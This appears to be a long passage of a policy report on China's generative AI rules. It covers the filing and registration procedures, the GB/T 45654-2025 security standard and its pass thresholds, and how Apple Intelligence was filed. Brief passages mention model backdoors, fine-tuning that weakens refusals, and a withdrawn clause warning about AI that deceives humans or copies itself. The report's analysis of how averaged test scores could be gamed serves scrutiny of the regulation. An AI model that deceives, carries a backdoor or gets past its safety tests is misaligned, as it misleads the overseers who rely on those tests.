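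Baidu's position in that row is uncertain because Article 2 limits the rules to public services. PwC reads this limit as excluding services not offered to the public, and criticises the wording as imprecise. On that reading, Baidu's supply to the travel company is exempt, and the API clause matters only for interfaces that members of the public can use. Regulators appear to apply the rules somewhat more broadly in practice. Bit Wise heard from people in the industry that regulators had applied the large-model filing requirement to some products meant only for business users, though this evidence is anecdotal.

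The measures can also accommodate a supply chain without a separate role for the supporter. They define a user as an organisation or individual that uses a generative AI service to generate content, so the travel company could be both Baidu's user and the provider to its own customers. Baidu would then have to sign a service agreement with the travel company if the company registers for the service. If Baidu found the company using the model for illegal activities, it would have to warn the company, restrict its use or cut it off. Baidu, which can retrain the model, would thus have a duty to act on problems further down the chain, though it is unclear from the measures whether the agencies intended this.

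The older roles still apply alongside the new one. Article 12 of the measures directs providers to follow the deep synthesis provisions on labels, and companies must still state their role when they file with the registry. Baidu can therefore be a technical supporter in its filing and a provider under the measures for the same API.

### The criticism of the missing value chain

Pi, who later led the study of the Chinese and British registers, made the best-known objection to this arrangement in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance* (2024). The value chain is the sequence from a foundation model, a general model that others adapt, through fine-tuned versions to the final application. Pi credits the deep synthesis provisions with recognising that different companies may do this work. The interim measures were the first to use the term "foundation model", but they call everyone in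 the chain a "provider".

Pi's main example is a company that builds ChatGPT into a public app through OpenAI's API. The company is a provider, so Article 4 requires it to prevent discrimination when designing algorithms, selecting training data, and creating and optimising the model. But it has no access to the training data and took no part in the design. Pi expects two harms: nobody can tell who is accountable, and small firms that adapt models carry duties that belong with the large firms that own them.

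According to Pi, the European Union's 2021 draft AI Act had a similar weakness because it held the firm that adapted a model responsible for the original developer's choices. Later amendments set out nine obligations for providers of foundation models, including finding foreseeable risks, testing the model and writing documentation that downstream firms can use. Pi recommends that China replace "provider" with separate definitions for upstream model providers and downstream deployers, and that the two report problems to each other.

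As worded, the measures require less of small firms than Pi's example suggests. Article 4 applies to both providing and using generative AI, and it can be read as requiring each company to prevent discrimination in the stages it carries out. Article 7 regulates training activities, and Article 8 applies where a company labels data while developing the technology. A travel company that trains nothing would mainly have to ensure that its foundation model comes from a lawful source. Article 14 mentions further training as one way to correct a fault, which allows others, such as a filter.

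Article 19 supports Pi's case better than Article 4 does. If inspectors ask, a provider must explain the source, size and type of the training data, the labelling rules and how the algorithm works. A narrow reading does not help much here, because the travel company can give these answers only if it gets them from Baidu.

Pi gives no figures for the burden on small firms, and later evidence is mixed. The registry has gained thousands of entries for generative AI services, and most organisations in it have only one entry, so the duties have not kept small companies out altogether. But the registry lists only successful filings, so it does not show how many companies gave up or never tried.

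The choice of ChatGPT also became outdated quickly. 解 and 赵 report that two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. Chinese firms that wanted to reach the public needed a domestic supplier, which at least put both the firm and its supplier within the regulator's reach.

Regulators have since restored much of the distinction through the filing procedures. According to Pi and colleagues, the ordinary algorithm filing focuses on how a service behaves and affects its users, while the large-model filing examines the model itself, including its training data, its scale and how well the developer can control it. The large-model filing, which is the heavier procedure, therefore applies mainly to companies with their own models. The travel company's assistant needs only local registration, for which the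 Guangzhou guide does not require a security assessment report.

This also answers Pi's 2024 question about how a company can prove that its foundation model comes from a lawful source. The measures require lawful sources but do not explain what counts as proof. Pi suggested that a model's presence in the filing records might serve, and wondered how that would affect foreign models such as Meta's LLaMA, which anyone can download. Local registration works similarly, since a product qualifies by calling a model that regulators have already accepted.

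The practical burden on a firm like the travel company is therefore lighter than Pi feared, at least at launch. The legal criticism has held up better, because the lighter procedure comes from official practice and guides. The lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 described the procedures for generative AI as poorly formalised and constantly changing. A small company cannot rely on practice as firmly as on a definition in the measures, especially in a dispute with a supplier or in court after some harm.

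Filing also does little to divide oversight duties once a product is running. Baidu and the travel company can agree by contract to report faults to each other and share technical information, but neither the provisions nor the measures require this. If Baidu refuses to describe its training data, the travel company still has to answer the inspector's questions about it.

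## The large-model filing: how the security assessment works

A company that trains its own model and opens it to the Chinese public goes through the large-model filing, which centres on a security assessment. Chinese regulators also use the term "security assessment" for at least two other procedures. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that companies "will inevitably be confused" while more than one such system exists.

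### Three assessments with one name

The oldest of the three dates from November 2018, when the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued joint rules for services that meet the public-opinion test. The company assesses its own service and is responsible for the result. According to 解 and 赵, it must do so when it launches such a service or feature, and when new technology or a marked rise in users greatly changes the service's influence on the public. It must also do so if illegal or harmful content has spread in a way that shows its safeguards don't work. A chatbot that grows from ten thousand users to ten million may therefore need a new assessment even if its model hasn't changed. Companies submit their reports through a police website and deal mainly with the police about them.

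The second is the security self-assessment in an ordinary algorithm filing, which officials mostly check only for completeness.

In the large-model filing, the company tests its training data and its model's answers, and officials then test the model themselves.

| | 2018 assessment | Self-assessment in an algorithm filing | Assessment in a large-model filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A service that can sway opinion | One algorithm | A generative model and the service that offers it |
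| Who assesses | The company | The company | The company, then officials |
| Who receives the report | Mainly the police | The CAC, through the registry | The provincial cyberspace office, then the CAC |
| Timing | At launch and after major changes | With the filing, which on paper may follow the launch | Before the public launch |

Article 17 of the interim measures refers to an assessment under "relevant state provisions" without specifying which of these it means. 解 and 赵 think the phrase may cover more than the 2018 rules. In August 2023, when there was no detailed guidance for generative AI, they described the CAC's assessment as already substantial, with questions about staffing, internal rules, data security, account management and content review.

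Some lawyers at the time called the new procedure "security assessment 2.0". Bit Wise explains that officials had at first used an older check for new technologies and applications, which also involved the police. That arrangement was temporary, and the CAC now runs the large-model filing alone. Companies may still have to deal with the other agencies, however. 解 and 赵 warned that a generative AI firm might also face the police assessment and another from the industry ministry, which applied its own telecommunications standards to new internet services. They could not tell whether the agencies would merge these procedures.

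### One chatbot's route to a filing number

A Guangzhou company that has trained a language model and wants to open a chatbot to the public can find the official filing steps in the Guangzhou government's guide. Lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024 described how such filings went in practice.

The company typically begins with the ordinary algorithm filing. For some products the process ends there, but a public chatbot also needs the large-model filing. Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether the company applies for it or waits for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to ask. In the Guangzhou guide, the company starts the process by reporting to the provincial cyberspace office and collecting a form. The CAC also directs providers to their local office in its November 2026 notice.

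Meanwhile, the company cannot safely release the chatbot as a "test version". 解 and 赵 warn that the rules do not automatically exempt trials and that a large enough group of testers may count as the public.

Next, the company assesses its own model and prepares the documents. Bit Wise lists five attachments, and the national standard explains much of what belongs in them.

| Attachment | Content |
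|---|---|
| Security self-assessment report | Results of the company's checks on its data, model and safeguards |
| Model service agreement | Terms for users, including a warning about intellectual property risks in generated content |
| Data annotation rules | Instructions for the people who label training examples, with separate rules for usefulness and for safety |
| Keyword blocking list | Words that the company uses to detect forbidden content |
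| Test question set | Questions for checking the model's answers and its refusals |

Under the Guangzhou guide, companies also submit a privacy policy and information about the chatbot's functions, training data and content review. They provide two kinds of test account, one with the company's moderation rules switched on and one without them. Most chatbots use filters to block certain questions and answers. Officials can use the first account to see what a customer would see and the second to see what the model writes without the filters. They can then compare the two to see how much the product depends on its filters, which a company can loosen after approval far more easily than it can retrain the model.

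The provincial office examines the documents and runs technical tests. If unsatisfied, it sends feedback, and the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. According to Bit Wise, this can take several rounds of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial offices only forward the documents, while others said the offices test models themselves. The Guangzhou guide supports the second account for Guangdong, but practice may differ elsewhere. Lawyers also reported that the CAC had outsourced tests to outside agencies, but Bit Wise could not identify the agencies.

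After the provincial office passes the application, the CAC reviews the documents a second time and does its own technical review. If the chatbot passes, the company receives its filing number and the CAC adds the service to its public list. According to the guide, if the chatbot fails at this stage, the company has to go through the filing again.

The list has grown more varied. The services that completed the filing in September and October 2026 included three that run on mobile phones and one built for human-like interaction, which a newer rule on companion chatbots covers.

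Much less happens in public after approval. The national standard calls for a company to repeat its own assessment after each important update, but includes no instruction to send the new results to anyone. The CAC's notice for those two months records a change to only one existing filing, although 1,112 services were on file when the period began. Developers update their models much more often than that, so either most updates leave the filed details unchanged or companies report them in ways the notice does not cover.

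### The national standard and its 31 risks

Since 1 November 2025, the company's assessment has been based mainly on the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the full standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". CSET mostly translates it as "safety", while the standard's official English title uses "security".

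The letters GB/T mark the standard as recommended, so it does not bind companies as a law does. But its introduction says that it supports filing and testing, and Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for the large-model filing. Several companies whose models officials test against the standard helped draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

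The standard divides 31 risks into five groups and sets minimum numbers of keywords and test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 100 | 50 |
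| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, leaks of trade secrets | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy | No minimum | 20 |
| Answers unfit for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | No minimum | 20 |

These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords and 1,130 questions. The standard requires at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 questions overall, and the company decides which risks the rest should cover. The questions must cover every language the chatbot supports and every type of content it produces. The company should update the keywords at least weekly and the questions at least monthly.

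Two further sets, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, customs and "heroic martyrs", and on gender, age and health. Without this second set, a company could make its chatbot look safe by having it refuse all discussion of Chinese politics. The model's answers on these subjects must still stay within the permitted content.

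### From data source to training set

Before collecting training data, the company takes a random sample from each source, which may be a website, a supplier or an open data set. If more than 5 per cent of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the company must not collect from that source. Under the standard, this means information that presents any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. The company samples the data again after collection and applies the same limit.

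The company must then filter all the remaining data. Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type (text, images, audio or video), and at least 96 per cent must be clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of each type, and at least 98 per cent of those items must be clean. A model trained on text and images therefore needs at least 8,000 items checked by hand, a tiny part of most modern training sets.

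The standard also requires the company to document where its data came from, with a licence for open data, a contract for purchased data, collection records for material it gathered itself and users' authorisation for anything they typed. The company must not collect web pages whose owners have used the usual technical signal to keep crawlers out. It may use foreign data if it combines it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

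Data annotation has its own rules because labelled examples train the model to favour some answers over others. The company must train and test its annotators, and the person who labels an item may not also review it. If a spot check finds errors in a batch labelled to improve the model's abilities, the company must relabel the batch, or discard it if the check finds illegal content. At least one reviewer must approve every item labelled to improve safety.

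### How many failures a model may have

Suppose the Guangzhou company has a bank of 2,000 questions. It draws 1,000 at random, puts them to the model and has staff judge the answers. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, so the model passes if it gives no more than 100 bad answers. The company also runs a test of at least 1,000 questions in which software, such as a keyword filter or a classifier, judges the answers.

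| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by staff | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% clean | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% clean | 2 in every 100 |
| Answers, checked by staff | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
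| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

Customers should see failing answers far less often than the permitted rate of one in ten. The test questions are written to provoke bad answers, unlike most users' questions. The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing, and the finished chatbot's filters may catch many of the answers that fail.

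A bigger weakness is that the tests average results across risks, so a model could fail completely on one of the state's most sensitive subjects and still pass every numerical test of its answers, as long as it did well on the rest. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern incitement to subversion, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The model could get all 25 wrong and still be allowed 75 more failures. It might also pass the refusal test. If that test's bank of 500 questions includes the minimum of 20 on that risk, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and the model may answer up to 15 questions it should refuse.

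A model can also pass by chance. One that would fail 220 of the 2,000 questions, or 11 per cent, should not pass, but about one random draw in eleven would contain 100 failures or fewer, and the standard does not limit how often a company may draw. The company also writes the questions, so it can choose easy ones. Officials with a test account can ask whatever they like, and they would probably find a complete failure on subversion in minutes. Their tests are therefore a much stronger check than the company's reported score, although outsiders do not know what questions they ask.

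The standard's main requirements include the 5 per cent limit for data sources and the 90 per cent pass rate for answers. The sizes of the question banks, the refusal rates and the pass rates for training data are in an appendix on assessment methods. The Chinese text of the standard labels this appendix as informative, so a company could argue that it may use another method. It would have little reason to do so, since it needs approval from officials who may well use the appendix as a checklist.

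### Changes since the 2024 document

Before the national standard, companies used TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee released on 29 February 2024. CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), gives the same pass rates as the 2025 standard. The 2025 standard differs in how companies apply those rates, and it adds or omits several clauses.

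| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of training data | 4,000 items by hand and 10% by software, from the data as a whole | The same amounts for each type of data |
| Tests of answers | Three: by staff, by keyword and by classifier | Two: by staff and by software |
| Users who repeatedly enter illegal content | Suspension or similar measures after three times in a row or five in a day | The company sets the number |
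| Another firm's foundation model | Must be on file with the regulator | No such clause |
| Material blocked under Chinese internet rules | Not allowed as training data | No such clause |
| Chips, software and computing power | Assessment of supply chain security | No such clause |
| Long-term risks | Companies must pay attention to them | No such clause |
| Hidden backdoors in the model | No specific clause | Regular checks and repairs |
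| Models that run on a user's device | No specific clause | Activation, safety logs and updates |
| Signatures on an in-house assessment | Company's legal representative and the heads of safety and legal review | No such clause |

Regulators may keep a requirement even when the standard no longer includes it. For example, officials still require a filed model for local registration, and the CAC can ask for signatures on its form whether or not the standard requires them.

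The older document was also more explicit about unmet requirements. A company could report one if it explained why, described what it had done and set out a plan for meeting the rest. The report could then conclude that the company only partly met the requirements. The 2025 text calls for a verdict of compliant or non-compliant on each point and has no rule for combining these verdicts. The company's report does not decide the outcome under either version.

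### Beyond content control

Political and social content dominates the assessment. The first two groups of risks account for 850 of the 1,130 questions the standard requires at minimum, or about three-quarters, and the keyword list has to cover only those two groups. All the insiders Bit Wise spoke to expected content security to be "front and center" in officials' own tests.

On paper, the standard requires much more, including consent for personal data in the training set, defences against malicious inputs and separation between the systems that train the model and those that serve users. Parents must be able to limit a child's use. If the company trains on users' conversations, it must offer an easy way to opt out, such as a setting within four clicks of the main screen.

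The tests for these requirements are much weaker. For backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, the assessor looks for a technical plan and records of past checks. The standard does not specify a detection method or a success rate. The company must also show that it has measures to improve accuracy, but its chatbot does not have to reach a minimum score for factual answers. A firm with good records could meet these requirements without having a particularly secure or accurate model.

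One sentence in the 2024 document went beyond present-day services. It told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document included no test for any of these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the sentence.

A request for help with a weapon could still count as a forbidden question, since the 31 risks include threats to national security and other content that the law prohibits. But such a question tests only whether the model refuses, not how much it knows or how useful it would be to someone who got around the refusal. Under this standard, a developer can complete its assessment without measuring dangerous capabilities. Officials could use their test accounts to look for such capabilities, but nothing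 in the interviews or the official documents suggests that they do.

### Registration or licensing

Bit Wise quotes two scholars of Chinese AI policy who disagree about whether the system works as registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, and need no licence before launching a public service. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators in practice began treating the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process" by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

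The disagreement over registration versus licensing matters because a licensing system lets the state decide which models reach the public, rather than just know which ones exist. Licensing would also give China a ready-made way to hold back a dangerous model, if regulators ever began testing for that kind of danger.

The written rules support Zhang. The ten-day window for an algorithm filing opens only after launch, which would make no sense if a company needed approval first. The deep synthesis provisions and the interim measures both rely on that procedure, and neither requires officials to test a chatbot before launch.

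Companies' experience gives Sheehan's account better support. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 had guided AI firms through the process, and they described firms giving officials access before launch and making repeated rounds of changes. There were only "several" of these lawyers, all unnamed, and they contradicted each other on details. But the Guangzhou guide, an official document, confirms the main points: two levels of government test the model, and the company gets its number only after passing both. Bit Wise concludes that regulators can keep a generative AI product offline if they are unhappy with its content controls or other safety features.

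The filing therefore works like a licence for a new model that its developer offers to the public. Zhang's description better fits the lighter local registration. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "filing", which covers procedures that vary widely in strictness.

The large-model filing still lacks some things a licence applicant would normally expect. The Guangzhou guide sets no deadline for the provincial or central review and doesn't mention an appeal. A company stuck in a third round of corrections therefore cannot cite a rule on when the process must end.

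One lawyer told Bit Wise how the procedure developed: "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." In 2024 regulators did not use the name "large-model filing". The main outward sign of a separate system was that the CAC listed these services separately from the algorithm registry. Two companies could have different experiences a few months apart, and neither could tell from the published rules which was correct.

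An informal procedure lets the regulator adjust its demands as models change without waiting for a new rule. It also helps companies, because officials can waive a requirement that doesn't fit a product. The national standard has since made the demands more predictable, because developers can now run most of the tests before applying. But the standard describes itself as a reference for the authorities, and no clause obliges the CAC to accept a model that meets every figure in it.

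Bit Wise suggests that the uncertainty may lead some companies to focus on business customers, where the hurdles are lower, or to launch abroad while they wait for a result in China.

### Failed applications and the regulator's capacity

The published lists leave out unsuccessful applications, so it is difficult to judge how strict the process is. One lawyer doubted that a company can really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may keep doing this for a long time.

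The closest figure to a pass rate is an estimate by the Chinese technology outlet 36kr, which Bit Wise cites. In May 2024, 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45 per cent had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily failed. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have planned to offer them to the public. If none of those 60 had filed, the share among the other models would be about 56 per cent. Some of the remaining developers were presumably still in the queue, and some may have served only business customers.

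In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering requiring the full procedure only for high-risk models. The CAC had relaxed its security assessments for data exports that spring, partly because it could not handle the number of applications. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' costs.

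At that time, 190 models had completed the filing. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the total reached 748 at the end of 2025, after 446 new filings that year, or about 37 a month. By the end of October 2026 it was 1,245, or roughly 50 new filings a month that year. Local registration has kept hundreds of other products out of this queue, but it depends on whether a product uses a filed model, not on how risky the product is.

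Officials receive with each filing a list of some 10,000 keywords, thousands of test questions, records about the training data, and a model to test, possibly several times. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify material this detailed. CSET, in its introduction to the 2025 standard, doubts that the stricter requirements can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Neither source offers direct evidence that the checks are poor.

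The faster pace has at least three possible explanations. Officials or their contractors may have become more efficient, companies may submit better applications now that they have a published standard to work from, or the checks may have become lighter. The CAC does not publish how many rounds of correction each model needed or what the tests found, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

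## Products built on another company's model: registered apps and Apple Intelligence

Local registration is open to products that, in the words of the Cyberspace Administration of China, "directly call" a filed model's capabilities through an API or other means. A homework chatbot that forwards users' questions to Baidu's ERNIE clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the category covers a firm that downloads DeepSeek's model and retrains it, or Apple, whose service in China combines a model on the phone with access to an Alibaba model.

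### Registering with the provincial office

The Guangzhou guide lists the same materials for both procedures and exempts registering companies only from the security assessment report. Read literally, the guide requires the homework chatbot's developer to submit everything else that a model developer submits, including details of the training data and annotation rules, blocked keywords, and the two kinds of test account.

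Some of this makes little sense for a firm that hasn't trained a model. It employs no annotators, and only its supplier knows what went into the training data. The guide has no instructions on whether such a firm can leave those parts blank. The keywords and test accounts are more useful, because the firm writes the standing instructions sent with every question and decides which answers to block. Officials have tested the supplier's model, but not in this product.

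The guide and the CAC differ on who decides registrations. The guide, an undated municipal document, shows one review path for both full filing and registration, from the province up to the national regulator. According to the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, local offices handle registration. The notice is the better authority, and the guide's path probably describes the full filing.

Registration reduces only the work a developer must do before launch. The developer still has all of a provider's duties concerning illegal output and complaints, and needs its own entry in the algorithm registry.

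After registration, the product receives a "launch number" (上线编号), the equivalent of a model's filing number. Under the guide, companies "may" display these numbers, but the CAC's notice requires them to display the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Shanghai's cyberspace office repeated this requirement in an announcement carried by 财联社's *上海：新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

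This label may be the most valuable part of the procedure for users, because a parent can use it to find out which model answers a child's homework questions. The published algorithm lists do not include that information. The label does not show what the app's developer has added or removed, and few people will see it on a details page.

### The figures for September and October 2026

Registered products have increased faster than filed services since the middle of 2025. MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) gives the totals for that time. The number of registered products has since quadrupled, while the number of filed services has nearly tripled. The trend continued in September and October, with 224 new registrations and 133 new filings.

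| Date | Filed services | Registered products |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |
| Shanghai only, 9–11 November 2026 | 213 | 264 |

Most of the acceleration is recent. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 new filings and 46 new registrations in January and February 2026. The long Lunar New Year holiday makes those months a low starting point, but registrations in September and October were still almost five times as high as in January and February.

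Shanghai already has more registered products than filed services, as the table shows. The registration figure comes from 界面's *上海市新增5款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The city accounts for more than a quarter of the country's registrations but only about a sixth of its filings. Perhaps Shanghai has many firms that build apps on other companies' models. Its office may also register products faster or push companies harder to register them.

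The CAC's notice gives only totals, so readers cannot tell how many products run on each model. The CAC has the information to work this out, since every registration is based on a particular filed model. If several hundred apps depended on three or four suppliers, a fault in one of those suppliers' models would matter far more than a fault in most other filed models.

### Fine-tuned and self-hosted models

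DeepSeek publishes its models as open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run the models on their own machines. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) named DeepSeek, along with ERNIE Bot, among the services filed with the CAC by the end of March 2025. A firm can therefore build on a filed model without sending DeepSeek a request.

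Neither the CAC's notice nor the Guangzhou guide mentions open weights or fine-tuning. How the rules apply to them depends on how officials interpret "directly call" and "other means", and the last column of this table is inferred from those words.

| What the firm does | How well it fits the wording | Likely procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Sends requests to DeepSeek's own API | A direct call to a filed service | Local registration |
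| Sends requests to a cloud company's copy of the model | Fits if officials treat the copy as the filed model, or if the cloud company has filed its own service | Probably local registration |
| Runs the unchanged weights on its own servers | "Other means" could cover it | Uncertain |
| Fine-tunes the weights, then runs them | Users get a model that officials have not tested | Probably the full filing |
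| Trains a smaller model on DeepSeek's answers | The product calls a new model | Full filing |

A firm that runs DeepSeek's weights unchanged has a decent argument for registration. The national standard tests a model's direct output, before any filter, and the weights that produce it are the same on any server. The firm runs the model without DeepSeek's filters, but it has to submit its own keyword list and test accounts. An official might object that DeepSeek filed a service it runs and can correct. DeepSeek cannot repair or withdraw a copy of the weights that another firm has downloaded. The firm would also have to show that the version it downloaded is the one on file.

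Fine-tuning considerably weakens the case for registration. Further training can make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests, even when the developer only wanted it to write better legal summaries, and the supplier's test results then no longer apply to the product. But under a strict rule, a firm that adjusts a model to use the right accounting terms would face the same two levels of government testing as a company that trains a model from scratch.

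Changed weights are also an imperfect measure of risk. A developer can greatly change a model's behaviour with long instructions or reference documents, and on the plain wording the product would still be calling the filed model directly. If officials do draw the line at the weights, the rule will be easy to apply, but it will also give firms a good reason to prefer instructions over training.

Large suppliers seem to have more freedom to change their models without filing again. A telecommunications record from September 2026 identifies Alibaba's language model Qwen (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese) by the filing number ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901. The final digits look like a date in September 2023, and Alibaba has replaced the model several times since then, so the number seems to belong to a named service rather than to one set of weights. Alibaba can release a new generation of Qwen under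 the old number, while a small firm that retrains a copy of Qwen for a week may have to submit a new filing.

The reason for the difference is that Alibaba remains responsible for the service and the standard calls for a new self-assessment after important updates. Officials may also have tested the newer versions without issuing a new number. But neither an app developer who displays Qwen's number nor the app's users can tell from it which version officials tested.

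### Foreign base models

The current national standard dropped the 2024 clause that limited companies to filed foundation models. Local registration still applies that limit, because a product that calls an unfiled model does not meet the definition for registration.

A company cannot register a product built on a foreign model that no one has filed in China. The standard itself no longer rules out a full filing, however, so a Chinese firm could in principle download a foreign open-weight model, adapt it and submit the result for testing under its own name. The interim measures' requirement of a lawful source would still apply.

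The change may help very little. The full filing requires the origin of the training data, but a firm that downloads a model usually knows only the data it added itself, because publishers of open weights seldom release the full training set. Officials can also keep refusing unfiled base models in practice. A foreign API is even harder to use, because the Chinese firm would need the supplier's help to answer questions about a model that the supplier can change at any time.

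In July 2026 the CAC accepted services from the foreign phone makers Apple and Samsung. This shows that a foreign company can complete the filing, but not that officials would accept a base model trained abroad. *Apple Intelligence to Launch in China* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the technology writer William Gallagher as saying that Chinese requirements are so complex that US firms typically need a local partner.

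### Who filed Apple Intelligence

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features in Apple's operating systems, including tools for rewriting text and cleaning up photographs. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced that Apple Intelligence and six other services that run on phones had completed the filing. The Beijing cyberspace office reposted the announcement as 网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). The announcement is one sentence long, with a table of the entries attached.

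The other six came from Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that the regulator had never before cleared models made specifically for smartphones.

林 (2026) reported the next day, in *苹果“Apple智能”大模型完成国内备案 接入千问和AI能力*, that Apple had filed through a subsidiary, Apple Technology Development (Shanghai). Apple had therefore gone through the full filing, although Alibaba confirmed at the same time that Qwen would be part of the product. If Apple's phones had only sent requests to Qwen, local registration should have been enough.

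Reuters later reported in August, citing people familiar with the matter, that Apple had trained a large language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support, according to 凤凰网科技's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案 国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026). That would help explain the choice, because a model that Apple trained itself would need its own filing even if Alibaba helped. Apple has not confirmed the report, but it fits the filing better than the idea that Apple Intelligence in China is only a renamed Qwen.

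The clearest official link between Apple and its supplier comes from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, not the CAC. The ministry issues the network access licences that phones need to be sold in China. Its updated records for the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, published on 14 October, listed three filing numbers, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

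| Service | Supplier | Filing number |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | Apple | Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 |
| Tongyi Wanxiang, which generates images and video | Alibaba | Shanghai-TongYiWanXiang-202410090024 |
| Tongyi Qianwen (Qwen) | Alibaba | ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901 |

Judging by their numbers, Alibaba's two filings are years older than the licence record in which they newly appeared, although China Daily calls all three models "newly filed". Apple seems to have filed the part it developed and relied on Alibaba's existing filings for the rest. It is not clear whether either company also registered the Qwen feature locally, as the developer of an ordinary app would have to.

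### Qwen's role and Baidu's

On 31 October, Alibaba described its role in Apple Intelligence. Users can access Qwen through Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence to interpret text and images and generate content, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026). They choose whether to turn the feature on and what to share with it. Alibaba promised not to train its models on users' requests or the answers.

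An academic interviewed by Xinhua probably overstated Qwen's role in Apple's product in China by calling it the "primary system-level AI backbone." Users can leave Qwen off, and Apple has a separate filing for a service that runs on the device. The promise about training data also implies that requests reach Alibaba, which would make Qwen an online service attached to Apple's own system.

The evidence for Baidu's role is weaker. In July an unnamed source told Reuters that Apple's features would use models from both Baidu and Alibaba, according to Tsai's collection of reports. 林 wrote that Baidu would continue to work on search and Siri, and mentioned a component in a test version of iOS that lets Apple switch between search and AI partners by region. But the iPhone Duo's licence record has no Baidu number, and Xinhua's report on Alibaba's October announcement does not mention Baidu.

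The two accounts may describe different stages. Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, said in October that the first features would be translation, writing tools and image cleanup, and that the AI-powered Siri would come later. Baidu's contribution could arrive with that version of Siri, or consist of ordinary search results that need no model filing. The plans may also have changed after July. Alibaba's statement that users can reach Qwen "through Siri" is consistent with Cook's timeline if the existing Siri passes requests to Qwen.

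As reported in the press, Apple's filing gave the service's name, the company, the type of device, the number and the date, but none of this detail about suppliers. Journalists pieced together the supply chain from a partner's statement, anonymous sources, test software and another ministry's licence records. An ordinary app has to display the name of the model it uses, but most small apps will never attract reporters who would notice an incomplete label.

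### How long the approval took

Apple unveiled Apple Intelligence in June 2024. 快科技's *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (2026) dates the filing's completion to 8 July 2026, a week before the public announcement. About 25 months passed between the unveiling and the filing's completion, but that period includes Apple's search for partners and the development of a Chinese version, so it overstates how long officials spent on the case.

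The filing number allows a narrower estimate of how long the review took. It contains the digits 20250616, which read as 16 June 2025. The filing was completed later, but if Apple applied on that day, the review took just under 13 months. This is a guess, because the CAC has not explained the number's format.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Apple unveils Apple Intelligence |
| 16 June 2025 | Date apparently contained in the filing number |
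| 31 March 2026 | Features appear briefly on iPhones in mainland China, without approval |
| 8 July 2026 | Apple's filing for phones is complete |
| 15 July 2026 | CAC announces the seven phone services |
| 29 September 2026 | Apple renews the iPhone Duo's licence, with three filing numbers |
| 4 November 2026 | Testing opens with a developer version of iOS |
| 9 November 2026 | Shanghai's office announces the addition of tablets and laptops |
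| December 2026 | Planned public release with iOS 27.3 |

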